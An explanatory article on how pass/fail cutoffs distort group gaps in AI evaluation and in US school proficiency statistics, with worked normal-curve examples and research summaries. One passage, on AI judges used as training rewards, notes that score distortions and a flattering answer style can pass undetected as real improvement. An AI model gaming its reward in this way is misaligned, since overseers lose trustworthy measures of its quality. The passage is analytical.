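# Pass/fail cutoffs on continuous scores and gaps between groups in AI evaluation

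## What cutting a score does to the gap between two groups

A cutoff is the value of a continuous score at which a result changes from one category to another, such as from fail to pass. Examiners also call it a cut score, and engineers call it a threshold. Statisticians call it dichotomising when one cutoff replaces a range of scores with two categories, and banding when several cutoffs produce a few ordered categories, such as letter grades. Schools and clinics have long used both, and both are now widely used in testing and applying artificial intelligence. For example, developers sort a language model's graded answers into right and wrong, and face-recognition software converts a similarity score into match or no match.

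People often compare results between two groups, such as two groups of pupils, speakers of two dialects, or the same set of questions in two languages. They can compare average scores or the shares that passed, and the two comparisons may disagree. Researchers who study proficiency rates in American schools have known for years that the size of a gap, and even whether it seems to be closing, can depend on where the cutoff falls. If the same holds when people test AI systems, or use them to score other people, then a reported gap depends on both the groups and the cutoff. This matters because people outside the test often see only the pass rate.

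### Terms, and three kinds of score

The mean gap is the difference between two groups' average scores before any cut. Dividing it by the standard deviation of scores within the groups gives the standardised gap, written d, which allows comparison between a test marked out of 20 and one marked out of 800. The pass-rate gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of the two groups that clear the cutoff. A rate ratio divides one group's rate by the other's, and it should be labelled as a ratio of pass rates or fail rates because the two behave very differently. An error gap compares how often the pass/fail result is wrong in each group, with separate figures for false positives, which land above the cutoff but belong below it, and false negatives, which land below it but belong above.

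The meaning of any of these gaps depends on what received the score. In an exam, a person receives it. If two groups of pupils get different marks, they may have learned different amounts, or the examiner may have marked one group harshly, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Quality scores, such as the accuracy of a transcript or the rating of a chatbot's answer in Hindi, measure a system's output. A low score for Hindi describes the service Hindi speakers get, not their ability, so a gap between languages points to a fault in the system or in whoever rated its output.

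A decision score is also assigned to a person, but somebody uses it to decide what happens to that person. It is usually a proxy for something nobody has observed, such as how well an applicant would do a job or whether two photographs show the same face. Clearing the cutoff can harm the person. A false positive gets an unsuitable applicant an interview, but in a police search it sends officers to someone innocent.

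### Two normal curves and one cutoff

The arithmetic of the cut is the same for exam marks, quality scores and decision scores. Suppose that scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation σ in both, and that a case passes when its score exceeds the cutoff c. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A group with mean μ then has

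pass rate = 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ) = Φ((μ − c)/σ).

Now measure everything in standard deviations and put the higher-scoring group's mean at 0, so that the lower-scoring group's mean is −d. The pass rates become Φ(−c) and Φ(−d − c), and subtracting one from the other gives

pass-rate gap = Φ(c + d) − Φ(c).

The gap is the area under the standard bell curve between c and c + d, a strip of fixed width that moves with the cutoff. The area is largest when the strip is centred on the curve's highest point, which happens at c = −d/2, midway between the two means. The derivative of the gap, which is the curve's height at c + d minus its height at c, is zero only there, because the two points must be equally far from the centre. The largest gap is therefore Φ(d/2) − Φ(−d/2), or 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

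Take d = 0.5. The table follows the same two groups past three cutoffs, with the larger rate on top in each ratio.

| Cutoff | Higher group passes | Lower group passes | Pass-rate gap | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of fail rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 points | 1.05 | 2.94 |
| −0.25 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 19.7 points | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| +2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 points | 3.66 | 1.02 |

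Raising the cutoff from −0.25 to +2 shrinks the gap in pass rates from almost 20 percentage points to less than 2. It also takes the higher group from passing one and a half times as often as the lower group to passing nearly four times as often. The change can therefore be accurately described as narrowing or widening the gap, even though the mean gap stays at half a standard deviation. The small point gaps at −2 and +2 are ceiling and floor effects, because when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails, there is little room for a difference in points.

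The ratios grow in the tails because the higher group's curve is exp(dx + d²/2) times as tall as the lower group's at any score x, and this factor rises with x. A high cutoff therefore passes only the scores where the higher group is most overrepresented, and a low cutoff fails only those where the lower group is. *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* (2017) proves more generally that if the ratio of the two curves' heights steadily rises or steadily falls along the scale, the ratios of pass rates and fail rates move in the same direction. Two normal curves with equal spread always meet this condition.

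When two groups' scores have different spreads, the choice of cutoff can determine which group passes more often. In one of the paper's examples, the advantaged group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while the disadvantaged group has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The pass rates are equal at a cutoff of 1.5, where about 16% of each group passes. At higher cutoffs, the disadvantaged group passes more often despite its lower average.

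Tutoring software provides a real example of group ratios at a high cutoff. Knowledge-tracing models use a pupil's answers so far to estimate the probability that the pupil has mastered a skill, and the software moves the pupil on once that estimate clears a threshold. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) compared six such models on four datasets. At high thresholds, the pupils with the strongest earlier results reached mastery up to 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest. Raising the threshold did not reliably narrow the gap in how pupils did after moving on, and where it appeared to, this was partly because fewer weak pupils were left to count.

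The normal model produces the same illusion. With d = 0.5, the mean gap among those who pass falls from 0.42 standard deviations at a cutoff of −2 to 0.05 at a cutoff of +2, even though no one's score has changed.

James Scanlan, an American lawyer who has written about these patterns since the 1980s, took this point furthest. In *Race and Mortality Revisited*, Scanlan (2014) imagined four employers who hire from the same two groups, whose average scores are half a standard deviation apart. The employers differ only in how selective they are. Their hire rates for the two groups are 20% and 9%, 40% and 22.6%, 70% and 51%, and 80% and 63.4%. The most selective employer looks worst by the ratio of hire rates but best by the ratio of rejection rates. The employer who hires 70% of the higher group looks worst by the difference in percentage points, and odds ratios, which divide one group's odds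 of being hired by the other's, give a fourth ranking.

Scanlan concludes that all four rankings are mistaken and that one should work back from each pair of rates to the distance between the underlying means. He flatly rejects the view, which he finds among health researchers, that choosing between the measures is a value judgment. He seems right about causes, because a measure that moves when only the cutoff moves cannot show whether something has pushed two groups further apart. His case is weaker on consequences. At the employer with the 70% hire rate, the lower group loses 19 more jobs per hundred applicants than the higher group does; at the most selective employer, it loses 11 more. Those applicants have a reason to care about the difference even though d is the same. His method also assumes normal curves, as he admits, and the example with unequal spreads shows how much the result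 can depend on that assumption.

### What the cut throws away

A cut also weakens the link between group and score. In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) took two measures that jointly follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, and split one at its mean. This reduces the correlation to 0.798r and the share of variance that one measure explains in the other to 63.7% of its original value. In general, a cut multiplies the correlation by h/√(p(1 − p)), where h is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff and p is the share of cases on one side of it. This multiplier is largest for a cut at the mean. It falls to 0.662 for a cut one standard deviation away, and for a cut one and a half standard deviations away, only 27% of the explained variance remains.

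A standardised gap between groups shrinks in the same way. If each pass counts as 1 and each fail as 0, the midpoint cutoff gives a difference of 0.197 between the groups and a standard deviation of √(0.599 × 0.401) = 0.490 within each group. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a gap of 0.40, down from 0.5 before the cut. Cohen's multiplier would give 0.399, which is close but not exact because a group label is not a normal variable. The gap is 0.21 at a cutoff of −2 and 0.14 at +2. The midpoint cutoff makes the gap in percentage points as wide as any cutoff can, even though the gap in standard deviations is a fifth narrower than before the cut. A claim that a cutoff "widens" a gap is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

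MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) explain the loss in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* with four people, A, B, C and D, placed in that order along a scale. B and C are close together on either side of the median, A is far below B, and D is far above C. A split at the median treats A and B as identical, and C and D as identical, but it treats B and C as different even though they are the two most alike.

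Cutting a score has an effect similar to shrinking the sample. Cohen took a true correlation of 0.30 and a sample of 80 cases. A standard test detects the relationship 78% of the time with the full scores and 57% of the time after a cut at the mean. Since 50 uncut cases would give the same 57%, the cut in effect discards 38% of the data. With a cut one standard deviation from the mean, the loss is about 55%. Someone checking whether a speech recogniser serves two groups equally well would need extra recordings to make up for this loss.

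In small samples, a cut can also make the gap look stronger by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each of many settings and counted how often a median split raised the correlation. With 50 cases per sample, the split raised it in 4,126 samples when the true correlation was 0.10 and in 2,430 when it was 0.30. With 300 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, it did so in 434. A clearer difference after the cut in one small dataset is therefore poor evidence that the cut was a good idea.

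Both papers advise researchers who study relationships between variables to keep scores continuous, and for them that advice seems sound. It does not help an examiner who has to issue or refuse a licence. But the examiner still has the scores, so having to decide each case does not justify reporting only the difference in pass rates between groups.

### A biased score meets a cutoff

So far the scores have been correct. Suppose instead that two groups have the same true scores, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the marker scores one group 0.1 standard deviations too low. At a cutoff of 0, 50% of the correctly marked group passes, compared with Φ(−0.1), or 46%, of the other. Few people would notice this bias in the averages, but it produces a gap of 4 percentage points between groups that do not differ. The gap consists entirely of false negatives, people whose true scores lie between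 0 and 0.1. They make up 8% of those in the under-scored group who should pass.

For a small bias, the gap in pass rates is roughly the bias times the height of the curve at the cutoff, here 0.1 × 0.399, or about 4 percentage points. Moving the cutoff to +2 shrinks the gap to half a percentage point, but 21% of the people in the under-scored group who deserve to pass now fail. This share is large because few people deserve to pass at that cutoff, and most of them are close to it.

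Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found a far larger bias of this kind in AI judges, which are models that rate other models' answers. They gave eight judges questions and answers in English and in 22 professional translations, so the content stayed the same. Four of the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and their average ratings differed by about half a point between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The other four were reward models, which return a continuous score. When the researchers applied one cutoff to every language, these models' acceptance rates differed between languages by as much as 43 percentage points.

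If both groups' scores follow normal curves with equal spread, the formula for the peak implies that a 43-point gap requires a shift of at least 1.1 standard deviations. Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff at the 50th percentile, close to where a shift produces the largest gap in points, so a stricter cutoff would probably produce a smaller gap in points and a larger ratio.

The usual check on such judges missed the problem. It measures how often a judge ranks the better of two answers in the same language higher, and the judges often did so more than 90% of the time. A shift that raises both answers' scores equally doesn't change their order, and it matters only when someone applies a pass/fail cutoff.

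A biased cutoff also affects the quality of the people who just pass. If members of one group need an extra 0.1 to pass, those at the cutoff are better on average than others with the same score, but by less than 0.1. Arbuzov (2026) explains why in *Decision System Engineering*. Scores at the cutoff are partly due to luck, and more so in the under-scored group, whose average score is further below the cutoff. If the groups have the same average true quality, the difference in true quality at the cutoff equals the bias times the score's reliability, λ, the share of its variance that reflects true quality. With λ = 0.8, a bias of 0.1 produces a difference of 0.08.

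Economists use this in reverse, as an outcome test. If the admitted members of one group go on to do better, the cutoff was probably biased against that group. Arbuzov cautions that when the groups' average quality differs, the difference at the cutoff includes a second term, (1 − λ) times the difference in averages, so a difference can appear there without bias.

### A noisier score for one group

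A score can also treat two groups unequally without favouring either on average. Suppose the true scores still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the marker's random errors average zero in each. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in group P, which is measured precisely, and 1 in group N, which is measured noisily. The observed scores then have standard deviations of √1.25 = 1.12 in group P and √2 = 1.41 in group N. The table gives false negatives as a share of those who ought to pass, and false positives as a share of those who ought to fail.

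| Cutoff | Ought to pass | P passes | N passes | False negatives, P and N | False positives, P and N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% | 7.3% and 15.7% | 21.8% and 31.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 14.8% and 25.0% | 14.8% and 25.0% |
| +1 | 15.9% | 18.6% | 24.0% | 21.8% and 31.9% | 7.3% and 15.7% |

Group N passes less often at the low cutoff, more often at the high cutoff, and equally often at 0. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) proved the general rule for a selector who takes the candidates with the highest estimates. The precisely measured group gets too few places when fewer than half of the candidates are selected, and the noisily measured group gets too few when more than half are. They suggest that such differences in noise are nearly unavoidable, because a recruiter may have met few candidates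 from one group or an algorithm may have had less data about it.

At a cutoff of +1, group N passes more often than group P, but the error columns show that its qualified members also fail more often, 32% against 22%. The extra passes go to people who should have failed. At a cutoff of 0, an auditor comparing pass rates would find them equal, even though a qualified member of group N has a one-in-four chance of failing and a qualified member of group P about one in seven. Emelianov and colleagues deliberately left bias out of their model, but real scores are likely to have both noise and bias. At a high cutoff, noise can then partly cancel the effect on pass rates of a bias against the same group, while adding to that group's errors.

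### Why errors gather near the cutoff

A case with true score t, measured with normally distributed errors of standard deviation s, passes a cutoff c with probability Φ((t − c)/s). That probability is 50% for a case exactly at the cutoff. The chance of a false positive is 16% for a case one s below the cutoff and 2% for a case two s below. Nearly all the cases that ordinary measurement error misclassifies therefore have true scores close to the cutoff, on either side.

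Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, turned this into a method. For each true score below the cutoff, he multiplies the share of people who have it by their chance of passing, then adds up the results to get the false positives. He gets the false negatives the same way, using true scores above the cutoff and the chance of failing. His example is a simulated 50-question test with a typical error of 0.39 standard deviations and a cutoff of −0.25. Rudner considers the test highly reliable, but it still misclassifies 11.5% of examinees: 6.5% pass who should fail, and 5.0% fail who should pass.

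Adding ten questions written to be most informative at the cutoff lowers those figures to 4.8% and 3.6%. Lowering the working cutoff to −0.40 without changing the standard for true mastery reduces false negatives to 2.7% but raises false positives to 9.8%.

Error rates can therefore differ between groups even when the score measures both equally well. In the earlier example with d = 0.5, suppose the cutoff is 0 and both groups are measured with unbiased errors of 0.5 standard deviations. Among those who should pass, about 18% of the lower group fail, compared with 15% of the higher group. Among those who should fail, 11% of the lower group pass, compared with 15% of the higher group. This happens because the lower group's qualified members tend to be closer to the cutoff, where measurement error is more likely to change the result, while its unqualified members tend to be further below it.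 So a higher false negative rate for one group does not by itself show that the score is biased against that group or noisier for it.

Having many scores near the cutoff also makes the pass-rate gap harder to estimate when the scores come from a fitted model. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that small errors in an estimated score can flip decisions close to the cutoff, and that its confidence intervals for a gap in decision rates hold only if such flips are rare enough.

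### Several bands in place of one cutoff

Each boundary between bands is a cutoff with its own pass-rate gap, ratios and misclassified cases near the boundary. A scale with four bands has three boundaries, and the gap at the lowest can grow in the same year that the gap at the highest shrinks. Adding boundaries also puts more cases close to one, so more cases end up in the wrong band, though most of these will be only one band off if the bands are wide.

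Bands do recover some of the information that a single cutoff loses. If scores are normally distributed, a group's pass rate at one cutoff determines only how many standard deviations its mean lies from that cutoff, so a change in the mean can look exactly like a change in the spread. A second cutoff gives a second rate, and the two rates together determine both the mean and the spread. For example, groups P and N have the same pass rate at a cutoff of 0, but adding a boundary at +1 puts 18.6% of one group and 24.0% of the other in the top band.

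Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, proved a result of this kind for AI judges whose verdicts serve as the reward in training another model. Moving every score proportionally away from the pass mark, or towards it, changes no verdict, so the move can't be detected from verdicts alone. Adding a middle grade, such as "partially met", makes it detectable, provided the scores are normally distributed and the grade boundaries stay fixed. Cole built 14 such distortions from a judge's scores on mathematics and science problems. None changed the pass/fail results, but all were detectable with three grades. These distortions were artificial, and Cole found no exact natural case when searching ordinary training runs. Even with more grades, a flattering style that raises scores on every criterion in the same pattern as real improvement would still be mistaken for it.

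Reardon and Ho (2015), in *Practical Issues in Estimating Achievement Gaps from Coarsened Data*, build on their earlier finding that a few ordered categories are enough to estimate the gap in the underlying scores with minimal bias, across a broad range of simulated and real data. The cutoffs have to fall where people score, because three cutoffs in a range that almost nobody reaches bring back the floor effect. Anyone with the original scores can avoid choosing cutoffs. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) points out that a continuous score implies an infinite set of pass/fail rules, one for each possible cutoff. Measures over whole distributions compare the groups across all of these rules.

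## Percent proficient in American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made a pass rate the main statistic of American schooling. It set a national goal that every pupil would be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014, with "proficient" defined as scoring at or above a cutoff on a state test. As Schneider (2010) recounts in *The Proficiency Delusion*, Congress left the tests and cutoffs to the states, perhaps because it remembered the fights of the late 1990s over President Clinton's proposal for a voluntary national test.

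*The Dependence of Growth-Model Results on Proficiency Cut Scores* (Ho, Lewis and MacGregor Farris, 2009) describes how the rule worked. Each school calculated the percentage of proficient pupils in every group large enough to count, such as Black pupils or pupils from poor families, and compared it with that year's target. With some exceptions, a single group below the target exposed the whole school to sanctions. To set the first target, states ranked their schools by percent proficient, counted up from the bottom until they had covered 20% of enrolment, and used the rate of the school they had reached. The target then had to rise to 100% by 2014. Whether a school faced sanctions therefore depended largely on how many pupils in its lowest-scoring group reached the cutoff score for proficiency.

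### How a panel sets a cutoff

One long-established way to choose that score is the Angoff method, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff. A panel of judges imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this candidate would get it right. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the formula:

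C = Σᵢ p̄ᵢ, where p̄ᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ.

Here pᵢⱼ is judge j's estimate for question i, J is the number of judges, p̄ᵢ is their average for that question, and C is the cutoff. If three judges estimate 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for a question, it adds 0.6 to the cutoff. A test of 50 such questions has a cutoff of 30.

The cutoff is thus an average of opinions about a hypothetical pupil, and it depends on who the judges are. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work on standard setting, which observed that judges for the upper grades are often subject specialists who may act as gatekeepers, while teachers of younger children hesitate to label a child less than proficient. The percentage of proficient pupils can therefore fall from grade to grade partly because the panels of judges differ.

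The cutoff also depends on the method used to set it. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (2025) applied the Angoff method and three others to one test of clinical skills and got different cutoffs. In two of the other methods, judges give real trainees overall ratings, which are then used to find the corresponding test score. The researchers suspected that some judges had rated how safe a trainee seemed with patients, which is not quite what the test measured.

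American states set very different cutoffs for proficiency. Ho and colleagues put the range that states reported at 30% to 90% of pupils proficient. The states can be compared using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a representative sample of pupils takes in every state and that has its own levels, called basic, proficient and advanced. Researchers at Education Next found that in 2005 the share of pupils rated proficient was, on average, 35 percentage points higher on a state's own test than on NAEP in that state. By 2017 the difference was 9 points. In 2024 many states still reported far more proficient pupils than NAEP did, according to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*.

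NAEP's levels are not a neutral standard either. Teachers College's *"Proficiency for All" Is an Oxymoron* notes that the National Academy of Sciences called the process for setting them "fundamentally flawed" in 1999. A 35-point difference shows that two panels disagreed, but not which was right.

### What a general improvement does to the gap

Andrew Ho, an educational statistician now at Harvard, has argued that proficiency cutoffs give inconsistent answers about change. In *The Problem with "Proficiency"*, Ho (2008) criticised percent proficient as a measure of trends, gaps between groups and changes in those gaps. REL Midwest's brief for teachers and officials, *Knowing Who Is Proficient Isn't Always Sufficient*, draws on a lecture he gave in 2009 and illustrates the argument with bell curves.

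In the simplest case, every pupil in a school gains the same amount in a year. The school could truthfully report that its pass rate rose by 5 percentage points, using a cutoff in the tail of the score distribution, or by 17 points, using a cutoff near the peak. The second figure is larger because far more pupils started just below that cutoff.

The brief then gives an example in which two groups' scores rise by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. If the cutoff is near the peak of the lower-scoring group's distribution, 10% of that group and 3% of the higher-scoring group newly pass, and the gap in pass rates narrows by 7 percentage points. If the cutoff is near the peak of the higher-scoring group's distribution, 4% of the lower-scoring group and 10% of the higher-scoring group newly pass, and the gap widens by 6 percentage points.

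In this model, a uniform gain has the same effect on pass rates as lowering the cutoff by that amount, so the direction in which the gap changes is predictable. If a test starts out hard for both groups, a general improvement widens the gap in pass rates until the cutoff is midway between the two means, then narrows it. If two groups are 0.75 standard deviations apart, roughly the median distance between White and Black pupils on NAEP in the mid-2000s, and 16% of the higher group passes, then 4% of the lower group passes and the gap is 12 percentage points. When everyone gains one standard deviation, the pass rates rise to 50% and 23%, and the gap grows to 27 points. The gap falls to 24 points after a gain of another standard deviation, and to 16 points after a further half.

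The law's target was 100% proficiency, so a state that came close to it would have nearly closed its pass-rate gaps, whether or not the groups' scores had moved closer together.

REL Midwest's brief also shows the opposite failure, in which the pass rate misses a change in scores. In a deliberately extreme example, a school's proficiency rate is 24% in both years, even though many pupils' scores rise sharply and a larger number of pupils' scores fall, some to below the previous year's lowest score.

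### Two distances between the same curves

Some years before Ho's paper, Paul Holland of the Educational Testing Service explained why measures of a changing gap disagree. His explanation uses a curve for each group that gives the percentage of pupils scoring below each point on the scale. The vertical distance between the curves at any score is the difference in fail rates, and therefore in pass rates, if that score is the cutoff. The horizontal distance at any percentage is a difference in scores, so at 30% it is the number of points between the two groups' 30th-percentile pupils. Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, showed that when the curves shift slightly to the left or right, as real ones often do, one distance can easily grow while the other shrinks.

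This happens because the vertical distance between the curves depends on how steep they are at the cutoff as well as how far apart they are. Suppose the two groups' means are 0.75 standard deviations apart and the cutoff is half a standard deviation above the higher group's mean. About 31% of the higher group and 11% of the lower group pass. If the higher group then gains 0.20 standard deviations and the lower group gains 0.25, the gap between their means narrows, but the pass rates rise to 38% and 16%, and the gap in pass rates grows from 20 to 22 percentage points.

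The two measures sometimes agree. Olson (2002), in *Testing Experts Develop New Method of Presenting Achievement-Gap Data*, describes Holland's charts for one unnamed state, where fourth-graders took the NAEP mathematics test in 1996 and 2000. In 1996, more than half of the pupils eligible for free school lunches scored below the basic level, compared with about 23% of the others. In 2000, the figures were about 40% and 15%. Over the same period, the gap between the two groups' 30th-percentile scores fell from 26 scale points to 20, and the gap narrowed similarly along almost the whole scale. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the poorer pupils gained ground. The gap in the percentage scoring below basic would have been weaker evidence, since it went from more than 27 percentage points to about 25.

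### New York in 2007 and 2008

The opposite happened in a better-known case from New York, where the share of pupils passing the state's English test rose from 68% in 2007 to 71% in 2008 while the average score stayed at 661. Eduwonkette (2008), a pseudonymous education blogger, pointed this out in *Scale Score Magic!* and compared three grades in which the average had risen by the same 2 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The pass rate rose by 3 percentage points in grade 3 and 9.5 in grade 5, but fell by 0.9 in grade 8.

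The position of the grade 5 cutoff, which Eduwonkette says "just happened to hit the sweet spot of the distribution", can't be the full explanation. If scores follow a normal curve and everybody gains 0.05 standard deviations, the pass rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points, wherever the cutoff lies, and it can't fall. So the shape of the distribution must have changed as well. Pupils just below the cutoff in grade 5 may have gained more than the rest, as Eduwonkette also suggests. Many pupils also share each possible score, so a slightly different conversion from marks to scale scores may have moved all the pupils at one score over the cutoff.

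The same year's mathematics results showed a gap between groups. Mayor Michael Bloomberg had announced that New York City was catching up with its suburbs. In *When Measuring Achievement Gaps, Beware the Proficiency Trap*, Eduwonkette (2008) compared grade 7 in the Bronx, a poor part of the city, with grade 7 in Westchester, a rich suburban county. The table gives her figures and the ratios calculated from them.

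| Measure | 2007 | 2008 | Westchester–Bronx gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, Westchester and Bronx | 73% and 43% | 83% and 58% | |
| Pass-rate gap | 30 points | 25 points | Narrower |
| Ratio of pass rates | 1.70 | 1.43 | Narrower |
| Ratio of fail rates | 2.11 | 2.47 | Wider |
| Gap in average scores | 28 points | 30 points | Wider |
| Average Bronx pupil's place among Westchester pupils | 23rd percentile | 21st percentile | Wider |

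Most of the narrowing in the pass-rate gap comes from the effect of general improvement that Ho and Holland describe. If the two counties had stayed as far apart as their 2007 pass rates imply on a normal curve, and both had improved until 83% of Westchester passed, about 57% of the Bronx would have passed, leaving a gap of 26 points. The remaining point or so of narrowing must come from changes specifically near the cutoff, because the averages were moving apart.

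More Bronx pupils had met the state's standard, and the increase was larger than in Westchester. But the mayor's phrase "catching up" implies that the gap in scores had narrowed, when it had grown slightly.

### Credit for pupils on track

Starting in late 2005, the Department of Education let some states relax the rule by giving schools credit for pupils who were not yet proficient but whose progress suggested they soon would be. This seems to avoid the problem, since it rewards gains well below the cutoff.

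Ho, Lewis and MacGregor Farris tested how the choice of cutoff affects the results of a simple growth model, which assumes that a pupil will repeat last year's gain every year. A pupil who goes from 350 to 475 should reach 600 next year, so if next year's cutoff is 550, the pupil is on track. A classmate who goes from 425 to 475 should reach only 525 and is not on track. They applied the model to the English scores of almost 70,000 pupils in one state, whom they could follow from grade 3 to grade 6. They then varied the cutoffs from lenient ones that 90% of pupils would pass to strict ones that only 30% would pass.

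With the lenient cutoffs, about 1% of pupils were on track to become proficient within a year. With the strict ones, close to 10% were, though the pupils and their scores were the same. In a version with simulated normal scores and five years allowed to reach proficiency, the share rose from about 2% to over 20%. The share is higher with strict cutoffs because only pupils below the cutoff can count as on track, and many more pupils score below a strict cutoff.

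The effect was larger for schools, because each school's percentage was then compared with a second cutoff, the annual target. The researchers looked at about 640 schools to see how many missed the target on percent proficient but met it when on-track pupils were included. In a state where 65% of pupils are proficient, the growth model would bring 11% of schools up to the target if it were 50%, and 31% if it were 70%. Across all the plausible settings they tried, the choice of cutoff could change the result for more than 40% of schools.

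Their study compared states and schools, but the same reasoning applies to two groups within one state. A lower-scoring group has more members below the cutoff, so more of them can count as on track even if every pupil in both groups learns at the same speed.

### Teaching to the cutoff

The cutoff may have changed the scores themselves as well as how people read them. In an interview with Blagg (2011), in *Growth and Consequences*, Ho imagines teachers whose school needs as many pupils as possible to score 30 out of 50. They gain most by helping pupils just below 30, because the school gets no credit for raising a very weak pupil to 28, and nobody notices when a strong pupil slips from 48 to 35. Researchers call the pupils just below the cutoff the "bubble".

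The best-known evidence comes from Chicago. In *Left Behind by Design*, the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach compared pupils who took the state test in 2002, after the new law had raised the stakes, with pupils who took it in 2001 and had similar scores in an earlier grade. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range, but the weakest pupils did no better than their predecessors. The economists found much the same after Chicago introduced its own accountability system in 1996. Other changes in the schools could have affected these comparisons, but a general improvement in teaching would explain the results only if it had missed the weakest pupils both times.

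When the cutoff is low, a larger share of the lower-scoring group than of the higher-scoring group is just below it. Coaching those pupils narrows the gap in pass rates but doesn't help pupils further down, so the gap in averages may hardly move. The Bronx figures would fit that account, although two years of results can't establish it. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) asked why trends on state tests and on NAEP disagree. They list strategic teaching of particular groups of pupils among the possible reasons, along with real differences in what the tests cover. NAEP is a useful check because it tests a sample of pupils and the law attached no sanctions to a school's results on it.

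### The case for percent proficient

According to REL Midwest's brief, the pass rate is still a good way to tell whether more pupils are proficient this year than last. If the cutoff marks something real, such as being able to follow the next grade's lessons, a pupil who crosses it gains something that a pupil already well above it does not gain by scoring higher. Eduwonkette, too, accepts that proficiency matters for a country's stock of skills, but she thinks continuous scores matter for inequality because employers and colleges choose the best applicants rather than accepting everyone above a line.

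Averages, unlike pass rates, depend on the assumption that 10 points mean the same amount of learning at the bottom of the scale as at the top, which nobody can show for most tests. Stretching the upper part of the scale changes the gap in averages but leaves the same pupils above the cutoff. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, cite earlier work by Ho in which plausible rescalings moved a standardised gap by more than 0.10, which is larger than many of the year-to-year changes that people argue about.

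The other common defence is that the public understands percentages. People probably understand, or think they understand, what it means for a third of pupils to be proficient, but changes are harder to interpret. In *Reclaiming "Months of Learning"*, a memo to the board that governs NAEP, Ho (2023) noted that fourth-grade reading scores had fallen by 3 scale points between 2019 and 2022, and the share of pupils who were proficient by 2 percentage points. He wrote that general audiences cannot tell whether either drop is large or small.

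The defence therefore works best for a single count against a standard that people have good reason to accept. It is much weaker for the gap between two groups' counts, or for the change in that gap from one year to the next. REL Midwest reports that Ho advises people to "cut once and measure everywhere", which means keeping the standard but also following averages and percentiles.

### Recovering the gap from a few bands

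That advice requires published averages, which were often missing. Ho and Reardon cite a 2007 survey that found that the means and standard deviations needed to calculate a Black–White gap were available in only 24 states for reading and 25 for mathematics, and in many of those only on formal request. The states did publish the percentage of each group in bands such as "basic" and "proficient". Ho and Reardon asked how much of the original gap they could recover from those percentages.

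With a single cutoff, one can run the normal-curve formula backwards, as Scanlan recommends. Write Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

estimated gap = Φ⁻¹(higher group's pass rate) − Φ⁻¹(lower group's pass rate).

If both groups' scores are normal with equal spread, this calculation returns the standardised gap d at any cutoff. Real scores fit these assumptions less well. When Ho calculated changes in NAEP gaps this way from the basic and proficient cutoffs, the results varied widely. The gap between the Bronx and Westchester has the same problem. Pass rates give an estimated gap of 0.79 in 2007 and 0.75 in 2008, a slight narrowing, but the average Bronx pupil's fall from the 23rd to the 21st Westchester percentile corresponds to a widening from 0.74 to 0.81.

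More cutoffs help. At each one, take the percentage of each group that scores below it. On a NAEP reading test, for instance, 33% of White pupils and 69% of Black pupils were at or below the basic cutoff of 208. Convert both percentages with Φ⁻¹, and call the results x for the higher-scoring group and y for the lower-scoring one. If the groups have means μₐ and μᵦ and standard deviations σₐ and σᵦ, every cutoff gives a point on the same straight line:

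y = (μₐ − μᵦ)/σᵦ + (σₐ/σᵦ)x.

The cutoff itself has dropped out of the equation, so there is no need to know where on the scale the state put it. Three cutoffs give three points, and a line fitted through them has an intercept k and a slope m. The slope shows how the two spreads compare. The gap in standard deviations is then

V = k/√((m² + 1)/2),

which equals the difference in means divided by an average of the two groups' spreads.

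V also has a meaning that does not depend on normal curves. If P is the probability that a randomly chosen pupil from the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen pupil from the other, then V = √2 Φ⁻¹(P). V is 0 when P is 50% and about 0.74 when P is 70%. P depends only on the order of the pupils' scores, so stretching the scale does not change V. V therefore shares the advantage that pass rates have over averages.

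The method assumes what Ho and Reardon call respective normality, which means that some way of stretching and squeezing the score scale, the same for both groups, would make both distributions normal, though their spreads may differ. The scores need not look normal on the scale that the state reports. This condition is much weaker than the one the single-cutoff formula needs, but it can fail, for example when the two distributions are equally lopsided and centered at different scores.

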